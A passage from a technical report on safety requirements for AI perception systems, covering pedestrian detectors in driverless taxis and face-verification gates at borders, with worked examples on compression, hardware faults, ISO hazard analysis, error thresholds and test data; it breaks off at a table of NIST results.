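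The trend line is based on ten chips and the makers' own figures, and the billion cars are hypothetical. The 2018 comparison also predates the recent boom in AI data centres, so the same fleet would look smaller beside today's total. However, including the sensors, the manufacture of the computers and all training would raise the estimate. The estimate also gives manufacturers a reason to use less computing, and one way to do that is to run a smaller network.

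### Small face networks and national databases

Schroff and colleagues tested networks of several sizes on the same task, with the false match rate held at one in 1,000. They designed the two small networks for phones.

| FaceNet network | Weights | Operations per picture | Same-person pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 140 million | 1.6 billion | 87.9% |
| Small | 26 million | 220 million | 82.4% |
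| Smallest | 4.3 million | 20 million | 51.9% |

The small network needs about a seventh of the computation of the large one and recognises 5.5 percentage points fewer of the matching pairs. The smallest needs an eightieth and misses nearly half of the pairs. These designs date from 2015, and newer small networks may do much better. But a border gate has mains power and a traveller can wait a second, so the authority gains little by choosing the smallest network, though a phone maker has stronger reasons to consider it.

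Searching a database takes many more comparisons than verifying one face. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test of search algorithms that looks up 858,098 pictures in a collection of 727,975. Comparing every picture with the whole collection takes 625 billion comparisons, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations at a thousand operations each. Turning all 1.6 million pictures into embeddings with the large FaceNet network would take 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, about four times as many, so the network accounts for most of the computation even in this search.

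If a country looks for duplicate identities among 100 million people, however, comparing every pair takes 5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons and 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, about thirty times as many operations as computing the embeddings. A computer that sustained 24 TOPS would need two and a half days, which is feasible. The errors are a bigger problem, because even one false match per billion comparisons would produce 5 million false matches to investigate.

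NIST publishes the speed, storage and memory use of search algorithms alongside their accuracy. A buyer should consider these measures together, since an algorithm may be fast because it uses a less accurate network.

### Quantization and pruning

Developers can also train a large network and then shrink it with quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Training commonly uses 16 or 32 bits per weight, and NVIDIA's software for Thor can reduce this to 8 or 4. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program rounds each weight to the nearest of these evenly spaced values.

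Suppose a tiny detector's last calculation multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds the products, and the detector reports a person if the sum is above zero. The largest weight is 0.70, so if the weights are stored as 4-bit codes from −7 to 7, each step represents 0.10.

| Input | Original weight | 4-bit code | Rounded weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 |
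| 4 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.18 | −2 | −0.20 |

The original weights give 0.70 − 0.64 + 0.16 − 0.18 = 0.04, and the detector reports a person. The rounded weights give 0.70 − 0.60 + 0 − 0.20 = −0.10, and the detector reports no person. With 8 bits, the codes range from −127 to 127, the sum is 0.03, and the detector still reports a person.

Pruning removes weights altogether, usually the smallest, on the assumption that they contribute little. In this example, removing the 0.04 lowers the sum to −0.12, because the smallest weight multiplies the largest input. Removing the −0.18 as well raises the sum to 0.06, and the network detects the person again. In a real network many such errors cancel out, and developers can continue training after compression so that the remaining weights adjust. But Pavlitska and colleagues warn that optimisations such as pruning typically reduce accuracy or robustness.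 NVIDIA promises "minimal accuracy degradation" for its 4-bit format, but this is a seller's claim and doesn't include a figure for detecting pedestrians at dusk.

### Why the compressed network needs its own test

A compressed network can have nearly the same average accuracy as the original but make many different mistakes. Suppose the original misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test and the compressed network misses 210. The compressed network may have missed the same 200 and ten more, or it may have missed 150 whom the original detected and detected 140 whom the original missed. If most of those 150 were wearing dark clothes at night, the compressed network is considerably more dangerous for night driving.

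Developers therefore have to compare the two versions picture by picture, and sort the new misses by lighting, distance and type of person. They should run the compressed version on the same type of chip and with the same software that the taxi will use, because another chip may round intermediate results differently. They can measure latency only on the device itself. A proof about the original weights doesn't automatically cover the rounded ones.

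Compression can also invalidate the face gate's threshold, because threshold values depend on the developer, the algorithm and often the version, according to NIST. If compression raises the similarity scores of strangers by a few hundredths, the old threshold will admit more impostors. The border authority therefore has to measure the false match rate again and set a new threshold, even if the supplier describes the update as only a speed improvement.

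### Random hardware faults

A network that passed every test can still go wrong if radiation or an ageing component flips a bit in the chip's memory from 0 to 1 or back, changing one of the network's numbers. In the 8-bit version of the tiny detector, the chip stores the weight 0.04 as 7, or 00000111 in binary. Flipping the last bit makes it 6 and changes almost nothing. Flipping the second bit from the left makes it 71 and raises the sum from 0.03 to 1.44, which could make the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there. Flipping the first bit, which determines the sign, makes it −121 and lowers the sum to −2.79, so the detector misses the person.

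In a network with millions of weights, most single bit flips probably have no visible effect, but the possible damage depends on the number format. In the usual 32-bit format, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into a number with 39 digits, while an 8-bit weight always stays within a small range. Quantizing weights to 8 bits therefore limits the damage from bit flips, although it introduces rounding errors.

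The effect of a fault also depends on how long it lasts. A flip during a calculation may spoil only one frame, but a flip in a stored weight affects every frame until the computer reloads the network. Error-correcting memory repairs many such flips automatically, and the software can regularly compare a checksum of the stored weights with the correct one. Two processors can catch errors in the calculation itself by doing the same work and comparing results. With three processors, a majority vote can also decide which result to use. Lin and colleagues mention that aircraft typically have this arrangement.

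They consider radiation errors less likely in cars, because cars go through smaller changes in temperature and air pressure. They mention this only briefly and give no failure data, and even a low rate per car can matter in a fleet. If a fault that hides a pedestrian occurred once in 10 million hours of driving, 10,000 taxis each driving 15 hours a day would have one about every 67 days.

NVIDIA says it developed Thor for the strictest level of ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. This claim is about how the chip prevents and handles faults. Pavlitska and colleagues note that the standard does not explicitly mention deep networks.

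### A larger network, a faster one or a second one

If the taxi's computer has spare capacity, the developer could use it to run a larger network, process frames faster, or add a second detector that works differently.

A larger network is worthwhile if it detects people early enough to make up for its extra latency. At 65 km/h, the taxi travels 1.8 metres in an extra 100 milliseconds. If the larger network recognises a distant pedestrian 10 metres sooner, the taxi still has 8.2 metres more in which to stop. Higher-resolution images can also improve detection, but they take longer to process. Lin and colleagues cite a test in which doubling the resolution raised one detector's accuracy from 80.3% to 87.4%, but none of their own configurations could process images of 2,560 by 1,440 pixels within 100 milliseconds.

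The calculation is different when a child runs out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, because no detector could have seen her earlier through the van. At 10 m/s the taxi needs 8.3 metres to brake, which leaves 6.7 metres for it to detect her and start braking. If this response takes 0.6 seconds, the taxi stops 70 centimetres short of her. If a larger network lengthens the response to 0.7 seconds, the taxi hits her at about 7 km/h. On streets with many parked vehicles, a faster response can therefore matter more than a longer detection range. A higher frame rate also shortens the delay caused by a single missed frame.

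A second detector helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the first misses one crossing pedestrian in 1,000 and the second misses one in 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian in one case in 100,000. But if the second also misses half of the people the first misses, that rises to one in 2,000, and adding the second detector only halves the risk. A copy of the same network on another chip would protect against a broken chip but hardly at all against a misleading image. The geometric lidar program from the previous section is a better second detector because it needs little computation and does not depend on the camera.

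NVIDIA's *In-Vehicle Computing* presents a board with two Thor chips as providing both the performance and the redundancy that driverless cars need, but using both chips for performance reduces the redundancy. If the normal software uses 1,500 of the board's 2,000 TOPS, neither chip can run all of it when the other fails. The remaining chip then needs a smaller program that can at least bring the taxi to a safe stop. In Fierce Sensors' *Sensors are key to Nvidia tie-up with Uber for 100k robotaxis*, NVIDIA's Ali Kani also describes a safe stop as the aim of redundancy when a sensor fails. Developers have to test the smaller program on the same streets too, because it will drive the taxi after a chip fails.

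The operator can also shorten the taxi's stopping distance without buying a new computer. Lowering the top speed from 65 to 50 km/h cuts the braking distance from 27 to 16 metres. Saving the same 11 metres at 65 km/h would require cutting latency by 600 milliseconds, which none of the faster chips could do in a system that already meets the 100-millisecond limit.

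## Setting requirements for the model and its data

Developers need to know how well a detector has to work before they can weigh a larger network against a faster one. The requirement needs a number. Every network misses some pedestrians, so a tester could not tell whether a given network had passed if the requirement were only to "detect pedestrians". The number should follow from the harm that a miss can do. Engineers derive it through hazard analysis, in which they list the dangerous situations a system could cause, judge how serious and how likely each one is, and work back to what each component has to achieve.

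Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover car safety. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even when everything works as designed, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning and its data.

### ISO 26262 and faults

Under ISO 26262, engineers give each hazardous event three ratings, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set out as follows:

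- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 (a very low probability of being in the situation) to E4 (a high one).
- Controllability runs from C0 (people can generally prevent the harm) to C3 (they can hardly do so, or not at all).

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Combinations below A get the label QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough. If neither severity nor controllability is zero, adding the three digits gives the same result as the table. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

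Suppose a software crash leaves the taxi's list of pedestrians empty. A collision at city speeds can kill (S3), people cross in front of the taxi every day (E4), and nobody is at the wheel (C3). The sum is 10, so the event gets the highest level, D. In a car whose driver could easily step in (C1), the sum for the same software crash would be 8, which is level B.

The level determines how strictly the manufacturer has to develop and check the hardware and software, but not what share of pedestrians the detector may miss. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions, such as the flipped bits in the previous section, but the detector can miss the woman at the kerb even when the hardware and software work as designed.

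### ISO 21448 and harm without a fault

ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for an insufficiency in the function and for a triggering condition that makes it dangerous. For example, the detector might depend too heavily on the contrast between a person and the background. This would do no harm on a bright afternoon, but on a wet evening the detector would miss a woman in a dark coat stepping out in front of a dark hedge. The standard also covers misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen.

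Engineers try to find as many triggering conditions as they can. They may then retrain the detector, add a sensor or keep the taxi off the road in those conditions. They will still miss some conditions until those conditions cause trouble, so the standard also requires a judgement about the remaining risk.

As Abbaspour and colleagues apply the standard, a hazard with severity and controllability ratings above zero needs its residual risk assessed against an acceptance criterion, even if its exposure rating is low. The developer has to define that criterion. A common one is that the system must be at least as safe as what it replaces, usually a competent human driver. Another is that its safety benefits must outweigh the new risks it introduces. A taxi service that halved road deaths but killed more wheelchair users than human drivers do could meet both criteria on average, so a developer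 should also set limits for particular groups and situations.

### Components rated as not safety-relevant

Engineers often skip this analysis for components with a QM rating. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue that this is a mistake when the component uses AI. Their example is a perception component that checks whether the car is on a road suitable for hands-free motorway driving. If the car is on an ordinary road close beside a motorway, the component might wrongly place it on the motorway. The driver could then accept the offer of hands-free driving, and the car could follow a wrongly computed path out of its lane and hit something.

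In the ISO 26262 analysis, Abbaspour and colleagues rated this event S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6, or QM, reasoning that the driver is responsible for using the feature in the right place. In the ISO 21448 analysis, the same severity and controllability ratings triggered an assessment of residual risk, which they simply assumed was too high. Their example therefore shows that a QM rating can hide a hazard, but not how often this happens.

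The argument is stronger for a driverless taxi, because the low rating depended on having a driver. Even a program that only adjusts the brightness of camera images needs attention, because if it smooths away a dark figure, the detector cannot find that figure.

The requirements they derive for the road-checking component also show how easily two requirements can conflict. The component has to classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It also has to compute its confidence at least five times a second. If it classifies the road at that rate, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list only as a proof of concept, but a supplier could pass a test of the 99% figure with a component that makes far more errors than the ten-hour limit allows.

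### From a collision rate to a miss rate

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It extends the analysis to trained models, with chapters on deriving safety requirements for AI and on the life cycle of datasets, but it doesn't cover deep networks in detail.

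Companies may not be following it yet. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed industry professionals and researchers. They found that some people knew the document, but formal procedures for conforming to it were largely absent. This is a master's thesis with twelve interviews in its main round, so it can't show what share of companies conform, but it does give buyers a good reason to ask about conformity.

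Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for the British standards body BSI. The safety team first decides how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. It then works out the acceptable probability of missing any one sign from the number the car is expected to meet. Finally, it considers braking distance, the camera's frame rate and how many detections the planner needs before acting, and requires the network to detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.

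The same method works for the missed pedestrian. The figures here are invented.

1. The operator accepts at most one serious collision per 100 million kilometres as a result of missed pedestrians.
2. Once every 10 kilometres, the taxi meets a pedestrian whom it would hit if it did not brake. That makes 10 million such encounters in 100 million kilometres.
3. When the camera detector misses the person, the lidar, the radar or the person's own reaction prevents the collision 99 times out of 100.
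4. The detector may therefore miss 100 of the 10 million encounters, or one in 100,000.

The result depends heavily on step 3. If the other safeguards worked only 90 times out of 100, the limit would be one in a million. An engineer who takes the figure of 99 out of 100 from a test on well-lit pedestrians will get a limit that is too loose for dark streets, where several safeguards may fail together.

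The requirement must also define an encounter. At 65 km/h the taxi has to detect a person from about 49 metres away, so the definition might include anyone within that distance who is at least half visible and about to enter the taxi's path. It should list children, wheelchair users and people on scooters, as well as the weather and lighting in the operational design domain. It should also state its assumptions, such as a clean lens, so that somebody else is responsible for making sure they hold.

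### Why a frame rate is not an encounter rate

Testers often score a detector frame by frame, but it is easy to make a mistake when converting that score into a rate per encounter. Suppose the detector misses pedestrians in 5% of frames, and the taxi brakes too late if it misses the same person in five consecutive frames. If frames failed independently, the chance of that would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million encounters, well within the limit of one in 100,000.

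But frames don't fail independently. Suppose one pedestrian in 100 is hard to see, and the detector misses these people in 90% of frames and everyone else in 4.1%. The average miss rate per frame is still 5%, but the chance of missing a hard-to-see person five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Across all pedestrians, the chance is 0.59%, or about one encounter in 170, which is almost 19,000 times the rate calculated by assuming that frames fail independently.

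Taken alone, the 95% requirement for stop signs has the same gap. A network would meet it if it missed one sign in twenty in every frame that showed it, and always detected the others. But Hawkins says the system's architect should specify how many detections the car needs for each sign. A limit on the share of signs with fewer detections than that would close the gap.

The limit on false detections has a similar problem. In the example, where no stop sign exists the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means that it must report no stop sign in more than 99% of such frames. At ten frames a second, it could then report a nonexistent sign about every ten seconds, and safety would depend on the software that decides which reports to accept.

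Hawkins next combines these limits, and a third on the sign's position, into one requirement for the developers, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that reflects missed objects, false detections and how well the boxes fit. A combined score is convenient for choosing between networks, but fewer false detections or better-fitting boxes can offset extra misses. Hawkins therefore requires a justification that 0.90 satisfies the original limits. For pedestrians, keeping a separate limit on misses would be safer.

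### When somebody causes the dangerous situation

Exposure ratings describe how often a dangerous situation arises by chance, but an attacker can create one. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore combine the ISO 26262 analysis with a threat analysis, in which they rate each attack by its impact and feasibility. They apply both to five weaknesses of a car's perception networks: poor performance on unfamiliar data, heavy computing demands, decisions that people can't explain, implausible outputs, and sensitivity to small or malicious changes in the image.

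Poor performance on unfamiliar data and sensitivity to image changes are serious problems in both the safety and the security analysis. The ratings of the other problems differ more between the two. Pavlitska and colleagues consider implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, a fairly minor safety problem but a larger security problem, because an attacker might provoke them deliberately. Late outputs get the worst controllability rating when they occur by accident, but the corresponding attacks get only a low or medium risk level. A team that did only one of the analyses would probably neglect a problem that the other highlights.

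The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, as they acknowledge, and do not come from accident data or a panel of experts. They are more useful as a list of things to investigate than as a ranking.

### Choosing the gate's threshold

At the border gate, deliberate attack is the main hazard from the start. The requirement consists of two error rates and a threshold. According to NIST, the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy, so the border authority is responsible for choosing it, even if the supplier delivers the software with a default.

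Suppose 50,000 genuine travellers and 10 impostors use the gates each day, and each impostor carries a passport picked at random. The false match rates (FMR) and false non-match rates (FNMR) in the table are invented.

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR | Genuine travellers sent to an officer per day | Random impostors admitted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1% | 1% | 500 | 37 |
| Middle | 0.1% | 2% | 1,000 | 4 |
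| Strict | 0.01% | 4% | 2,000 | 0.4 |

If an officer needs two minutes for each traveller, moving from the loose to the middle threshold adds about 185 hours of officers' work for every additional impostor the gates refuse. Moving from the middle to the strict threshold adds about 3,700 hours for each. The authority has to decide how much officers' time and delay to travellers it will accept to stop one more impostor, because the network's properties can't determine this.

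The calculation must also include officers' checks on the travellers whom the gates refuse. At the middle threshold, officers see about 1,000 genuine travellers and 10 impostors a day, so they will come to expect refused travellers to be genuine. If they wrongly accept one impostor in ten, they admit about 365 a year, compared with the four whom the gates admit. Better training for officers would then keep out many more impostors than a stricter threshold, which would make almost no difference.

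NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover the checks that online services make before they accept somebody's identity. They require staff who compare faces to practise on realistic attacks, such as impersonation by a relative, a twin or someone who looks similar, and to pass an assessment every year.

### Impostors who resemble the passport holder

The figure of four impostors a year applies only if impostors use passports chosen at random. In most random pairs, the two people differ in sex, age or ancestry, which makes them easy to tell apart. Suppose only one pair in 20 matches on all three, and nearly all false matches occur among those pairs. An overall FMR of 0.1% then corresponds to an FMR of about 2% for these similar pairs. If every impostor borrowed a passport from someone of the same sex, age and ancestry, about 73 a year would get through.

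An impostor with 500 stolen passports could search them for a lookalike. He could compare his own picture with all of them, using face recognition software that scores faces much as the gate does, and travel on the best match. At an FMR of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the 500 scores above the threshold is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. If all ten impostors did this, the gates would admit about four a day. At an FMR of 0.01%, the chance falls to 5%, so a strict threshold helps much more against these impostors than the table suggests. Siblings can be even harder to tell apart, and identical twins may pass for each other at any threshold that lets genuine travellers through.

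The authority should therefore set a separate error-rate limit for lookalikes, and the supplier must show that the system meets it on pairs of similar people. The next section covers how to estimate such rates.

### Official limits for borders and online identity

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets accuracy limits for the Entry/Exit System. At an FMR of 0.05%, the FNMR must be below 1% for faces and below 0.5% for fingerprints. For one-to-one comparison, NIST requires an FMR of at most 1 in 10,000 and an FNMR of at most 1 in 100. At the example gate, these limits would give the following results.

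| Requirement | FMR | FNMR | Genuine travellers sent to an officer per day | Random impostors admitted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry/Exit System, face | 0.05% | below 1% | below 500 | 1.8 |
| NIST, digital identity | 0.01% | 1% | up to 500 | 0.4 |

Neither limit was written for exactly this gate. The EU limit applies to comparisons with the system's stored images, which are normally taken live at a border crossing, whereas the example gate uses the portrait in the passport chip. NIST's guidelines are not about borders. A border authority that uses either limit still has to check that it suits its own travellers and pictures.

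The European Commission also requires live images to measure at least 600 by 800 pixels, with at least 120 pixels between the centres of the eyes. eu-LISA must measure accuracy at least once a month on data from real border crossings. To find the FMR, the system compares a traveller's sample with other people's samples picked at random from the database. The official FMR limit therefore applies to random impostors, and a system could meet it while letting through many lookalikes. A technical specification from CEN (2025), the European standards body, covers capture quality in document checks, including those at automated gates.

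NIST also sets conditions that make it harder for a system to meet the numerical requirements without performing as well in practice. Providers must use one fixed threshold for everyone, and performance for any group defined by sex, age or skin tone must be no more than 25% worse than for the whole population. Providers must also assess performance under conditions close to actual use and publish the results.

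For remote checks, NIST also requires the system to accept fewer than 7% of presentation attacks, such as masks or photographs. That limit is 700 times the 1 in 10,000 it allows for random strangers. An attacker will prefer a mask or photograph to a random stranger's passport, so we can infer little about the chance of a successful attack from the lower limit.

Official error limits also change with the technology. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* describes a revision that tightened the required FMR for authentication from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and attributes this partly to better software. Such a limit reflects what good products can do, but only the authority's own hazard analysis can establish whether the remaining errors are acceptable at a particular border.

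### Data as part of the specification

Unlike a specification for conventional software, one for a trained network has to describe the examples as well as what the program should do. Hawkins sets requirements for these examples under four headings: relevance (the images resemble what the car's camera will record), accuracy (the labels are right), balance (each class has enough examples) and completeness (the examples cover the conditions of use).

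Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The stop-sign example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires data for every viable one. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, which is an average of 0.7 images for each combination in each class. Even though some combinations will not be viable, 52,000 images are far too few to meet the requirement.

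A more practical rule is to require the data to include every pair of conditions, such as heavy rain with low light or fog with half the sign hidden. There are only 183 pairs, and each image covers 15 of them. This rule misses dangers that arise only when three conditions occur together, so engineers should add any triples their hazard analysis identifies, such as a dark coat at night in the rain.

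The data can also lack relevance, as in the example, where the images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK. Hawkins has the team remove signs that UK roads don't use, but this does not supply the missing British ones. For the taxi, the equivalent mistake would be to train the detector in one city and open a service in another with different street lighting and winter clothing.

An average detection rate can hide failures on rare cases. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, a test with 10,000 pedestrians contains 20 wheelchair users, and a detector that misses all 20 can still detect 99.8% of pedestrians. Developers can add extra examples of wheelchair users to the training data. They also need enough wheelchair users in the test data to measure a separate detection rate for them, and should weight that rate by how common wheelchair users are in reality when computing the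 overall rate. In the stop-sign example, the team handles a shortage of pictures of wildlife warning signs by merging the signs into a single class. This balances the dataset, but the network can no longer identify which animal a sign warns about.

### Label errors and leaks between datasets

If annotators leave out the box around a dark figure in the training data, the network learns to ignore dark figures, because correctly detecting that figure increases the loss. The same omission in the test data hides the detector's misses. For example, if annotators overlook 100 dark figures in a set of 10,100 pedestrians and the detector misses the same 100, those misses don't appear in the test results. People and networks are likely to overlook many of the same figures, so these errors will not cancel out.

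If the model may miss only one encounter in 100,000, even one wrong label in 1,000 can obscure whether it meets that limit. Hawkins proposes training the annotators and checking random samples of their work. To find pedestrians the annotators missed, developers could also use lidar to look for upright objects without a bounding box, since lidar does not depend on the colour of a person's coat.

Test data must be separate from training data, and a random split of the images is not enough. If a program randomly assigns 80% of a video's frames to training and the rest to testing, 96% of the test frames will have at least one neighbouring frame, a tenth of a second away, in the training set. The test then mostly measures how well the network remembers those scenes. Developers should split driving data by drive and by street, and face images by person, as Schroff and colleagues did when they tested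 FaceNet on people who were not in its training data.

A test set also becomes a less reliable measure of performance once developers have used it to choose a network. In the stop-sign example, the developers train many candidate networks and use an internal test set to choose one, which favours candidates that did well on it by chance. The final check therefore uses separate data from people who took no part in development. The developers also save training time by starting from the weights of a network for an autonomous truck. Before relying on the final check, they would need to know that none of its images were used to train the truck's network.

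Attackers may also tamper with the data. Pavlitska and colleagues rate it as easy to add manipulated images to a training set so that the network gives wrong outputs in particular situations, and they recommend monitoring the dataset's integrity. A company that buys images or collects them from the web should record where each one came from.

### Consent for face images

Street and face pictures both show people, but a face verification system needs several pictures of each person and a record of who they are. Under NIST's guidelines, providers of identity services must obtain explicit informed consent before they collect and use an applicant's biometrics. They must keep a record of that consent and publish their retention and deletion rules. Real users who take part in accuracy assessments must do so voluntarily.

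These rules protect applicants, but the network may have learned from other people's pictures before the provider bought it. FaceNet's training set contained about 8 million people, and asking all of them for consent would be very hard. A border authority should require its supplier to explain where the training pictures came from and on what terms they were obtained. Deleting a picture after training does not remove its influence from the weights, so the contract should also say when a withdrawal of consent requires retraining.

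Relying on consent can leave some groups underrepresented in the data. If a supplier tests its gate on volunteers from its own staff, it will have few people over 70 and few with nine-year-old passports. Paying a wider range of volunteers helps. At the border, consent means little if travellers who refuse can't enter the country, so the authority needs another legal basis and strict limits on what it keeps. The Entry/Exit System measures accuracy automatically and deletes the templates it used once the evaluation is over.

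### The limits of synthetic data

Developers can fill gaps with artificial images. When the stop-sign dataset turned out to have too little heavy rain, Hawkins had the team add synthetic examples, with a simple mathematical model for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. A common fog model mixes each pixel with the brightness of the fog:

new value = t × old value + (1 − t) × fog brightness,

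where t is the share of light that gets through. If a coat has the value 40, the hedge behind it 60 and the fog 200, then with t = 0.5 the coat becomes 120 and the hedge 130. The contrast between them has halved, which is roughly what real fog does.

But the formula leaves out drops on the lens, the glow around headlights and the way people walk under umbrellas. Generative models can produce these, though they may also produce rain that no camera would record, so people have to check samples. If the same program makes the fog for both training and testing, a good result may show only that the network has learned to handle that program's fog.

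In the example, the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins wants it to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but the haze level alone cannot show that it does. Someone would have to find out what visibility in metres that level corresponds to and how well drivers spot the signs in the same conditions. Synthetic images are therefore most useful for training and for finding weaknesses. To show that the detector meets its limit, developers need real images from at least some of the difficult conditions.

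If they can't collect enough of them, or the detector fails on those they have, ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to report the shortfall to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team might lower the taxis' top speed in heavy rain, so the detector only has to work at shorter distances, or remove heavy rain from the operational design domain and send the taxis back to the depot when it starts.

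## Measuring the errors of a face verifier

A border authority that will tolerate one false match in 10,000 needs evidence that a supplier's software stays within that limit. Testers run the software on pairs of photographs and check its answers against what they know about whether each pair shows the same person. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is fairly easy to measure this way. The false match rate (FMR) takes far more photographs to measure because false matches are rare, and it can change a hundredfold depending on which strangers the testers pair.

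### From pairs of pictures to an error curve

A tester proceeds as follows.

1. She collects pairs of photographs that show the same person, such as a passport portrait and a live picture.
2. She pairs photographs of different people.
3. The software computes a similarity score for every pair.
4. She picks a threshold and calculates the FMR from the different-person pairs and the FNMR from the same-person pairs.
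5. She repeats step 4 for many thresholds and plots the results, with the FMR on the horizontal axis and the FNMR on the vertical one.

Suppose five same-person pairs score 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.66 and 0.52, and five different-person pairs score 0.58, 0.41, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.12.

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 40% |

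No threshold avoids both kinds of error, because one pair of strangers scores higher than one same-person pair. With millions of pairs, the points form a smooth curve. Testers usually plot the false match rate (FMR) on a logarithmic scale, so that rates of one in 1,000 and one in a million are both readable.

A better algorithm has a lower curve, but two curves can cross, so testers compare algorithms at a fixed FMR. For each algorithm, they find the threshold that produces, say, one false match in a million, and report the FNMR at that threshold.

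Comparing algorithms at the same numerical threshold is meaningless, because every developer uses a different scale for similarity scores. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives an example from NIST that uses two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 gave them a score of 0.41, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers score that high with it. The score from a 2014 algorithm was higher, at 0.56, but it was a failed match because about one in 500 pairs of strangers score that high with that algorithm. NIST also warns against reading a score as the probability that two pictures match.

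The choice of strangers in step 2 matters just as much. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) cites a US government study in which a leading commercial algorithm matched strangers of the same age, sex and race about 100 times as often as strangers paired at random. The borrowed-passport example in the previous section used a factor of only 20. An FMR requirement is therefore almost meaningless unless it specifies how strangers are paired.

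### The rule of three

Even if a test finds no false matches, the true rate could be above zero. A short calculation gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result.

If the true FMR is p and the tester makes N independent comparisons, the chance of seeing no false match is (1 − p)^N. She looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

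For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. After N independent comparisons without an error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/N, meaning that any higher rate would produce no errors less than 5% of the time.

Suppose 500 of a supplier's employees each try the gate with one colleague's passport, and the gate refuses them all. The FMR could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 12 times the Entry/Exit System's limit of 0.05%. Showing compliance with that limit takes 6,000 independent comparisons without a false match. NIST's limit of one in 10,000 takes 30,000, and a limit of one in a million takes 3 million. If one false match occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, and the one-in-a-million limit takes 4.7 million comparisons.

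### Three million pairs from 2,450 people

A tester who compares each of 2,450 people with all the others gets just over 3 million pairs (2,450 × 2,449 / 2). These pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 2,449 of them.

Suppose one person in 5,000 has a face whose embedding lies unusually close to many others, so that it matches 1% of all strangers, and that nobody else causes false matches. About two pairs in 5,000 include such a person, so the true FMR is 2/5,000 × 1%, or four in a million. A group of 2,450 people has a 61% chance of containing no such person. In that case the tester finds no false matches in the group's 3 million pairs, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in a million, a quarter of the true rate. If the 3 million pairs were independent, the tester would expect 12 false matches.

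For the pairs to be fully independent, each person could appear in only one, which would require 6 million people. A practical compromise is to photograph as many people as possible, compare each with all the others, and estimate the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on random samples of people. Sampling pairs instead would ignore the dependence between pairs that share a person.

At such low rates, wrong labels also distort the result. If three people are in the collection twice under different names, the software's correct matches between their pictures count as three false matches, enough to produce a rate of one in a million. Grother attributes the high scores that supposed strangers sometimes get in NIST's searches of 12 million mugshots to such labelling errors and to twins or siblings.

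### NIST's continuing evaluation

Few buyers could assemble millions of labelled photographs to test a face verifier. NIST does the testing for them in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which is free and open to developers from any country. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on government photographs that the developers never see.

The photographs range from good to poor:

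- Visa pictures and mugshots are high-quality portraits taken from the front.
- Border pictures come from webcams that officers point at travellers. Strong light from behind leaves some faces dark. The eyes are 38 pixels apart on average, whereas the Entry/Exit System requires at least 120.
- Kiosk pictures come from automatic cameras. Many look down on the traveller, some cut off part of the face, and some have other people in the background.

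Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises NIST's table as of 19 October 2026, which lists one algorithm from each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology sells face recognition and takes part in the evaluation, but it reports a competitor ahead of its own product in all six tests. In these tests, NIST pairs strangers only with others of the same sex.

| Test | FMR held at | Best FNMR | Median FNMR | Median ÷ best |
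|---|---|---|---|---|
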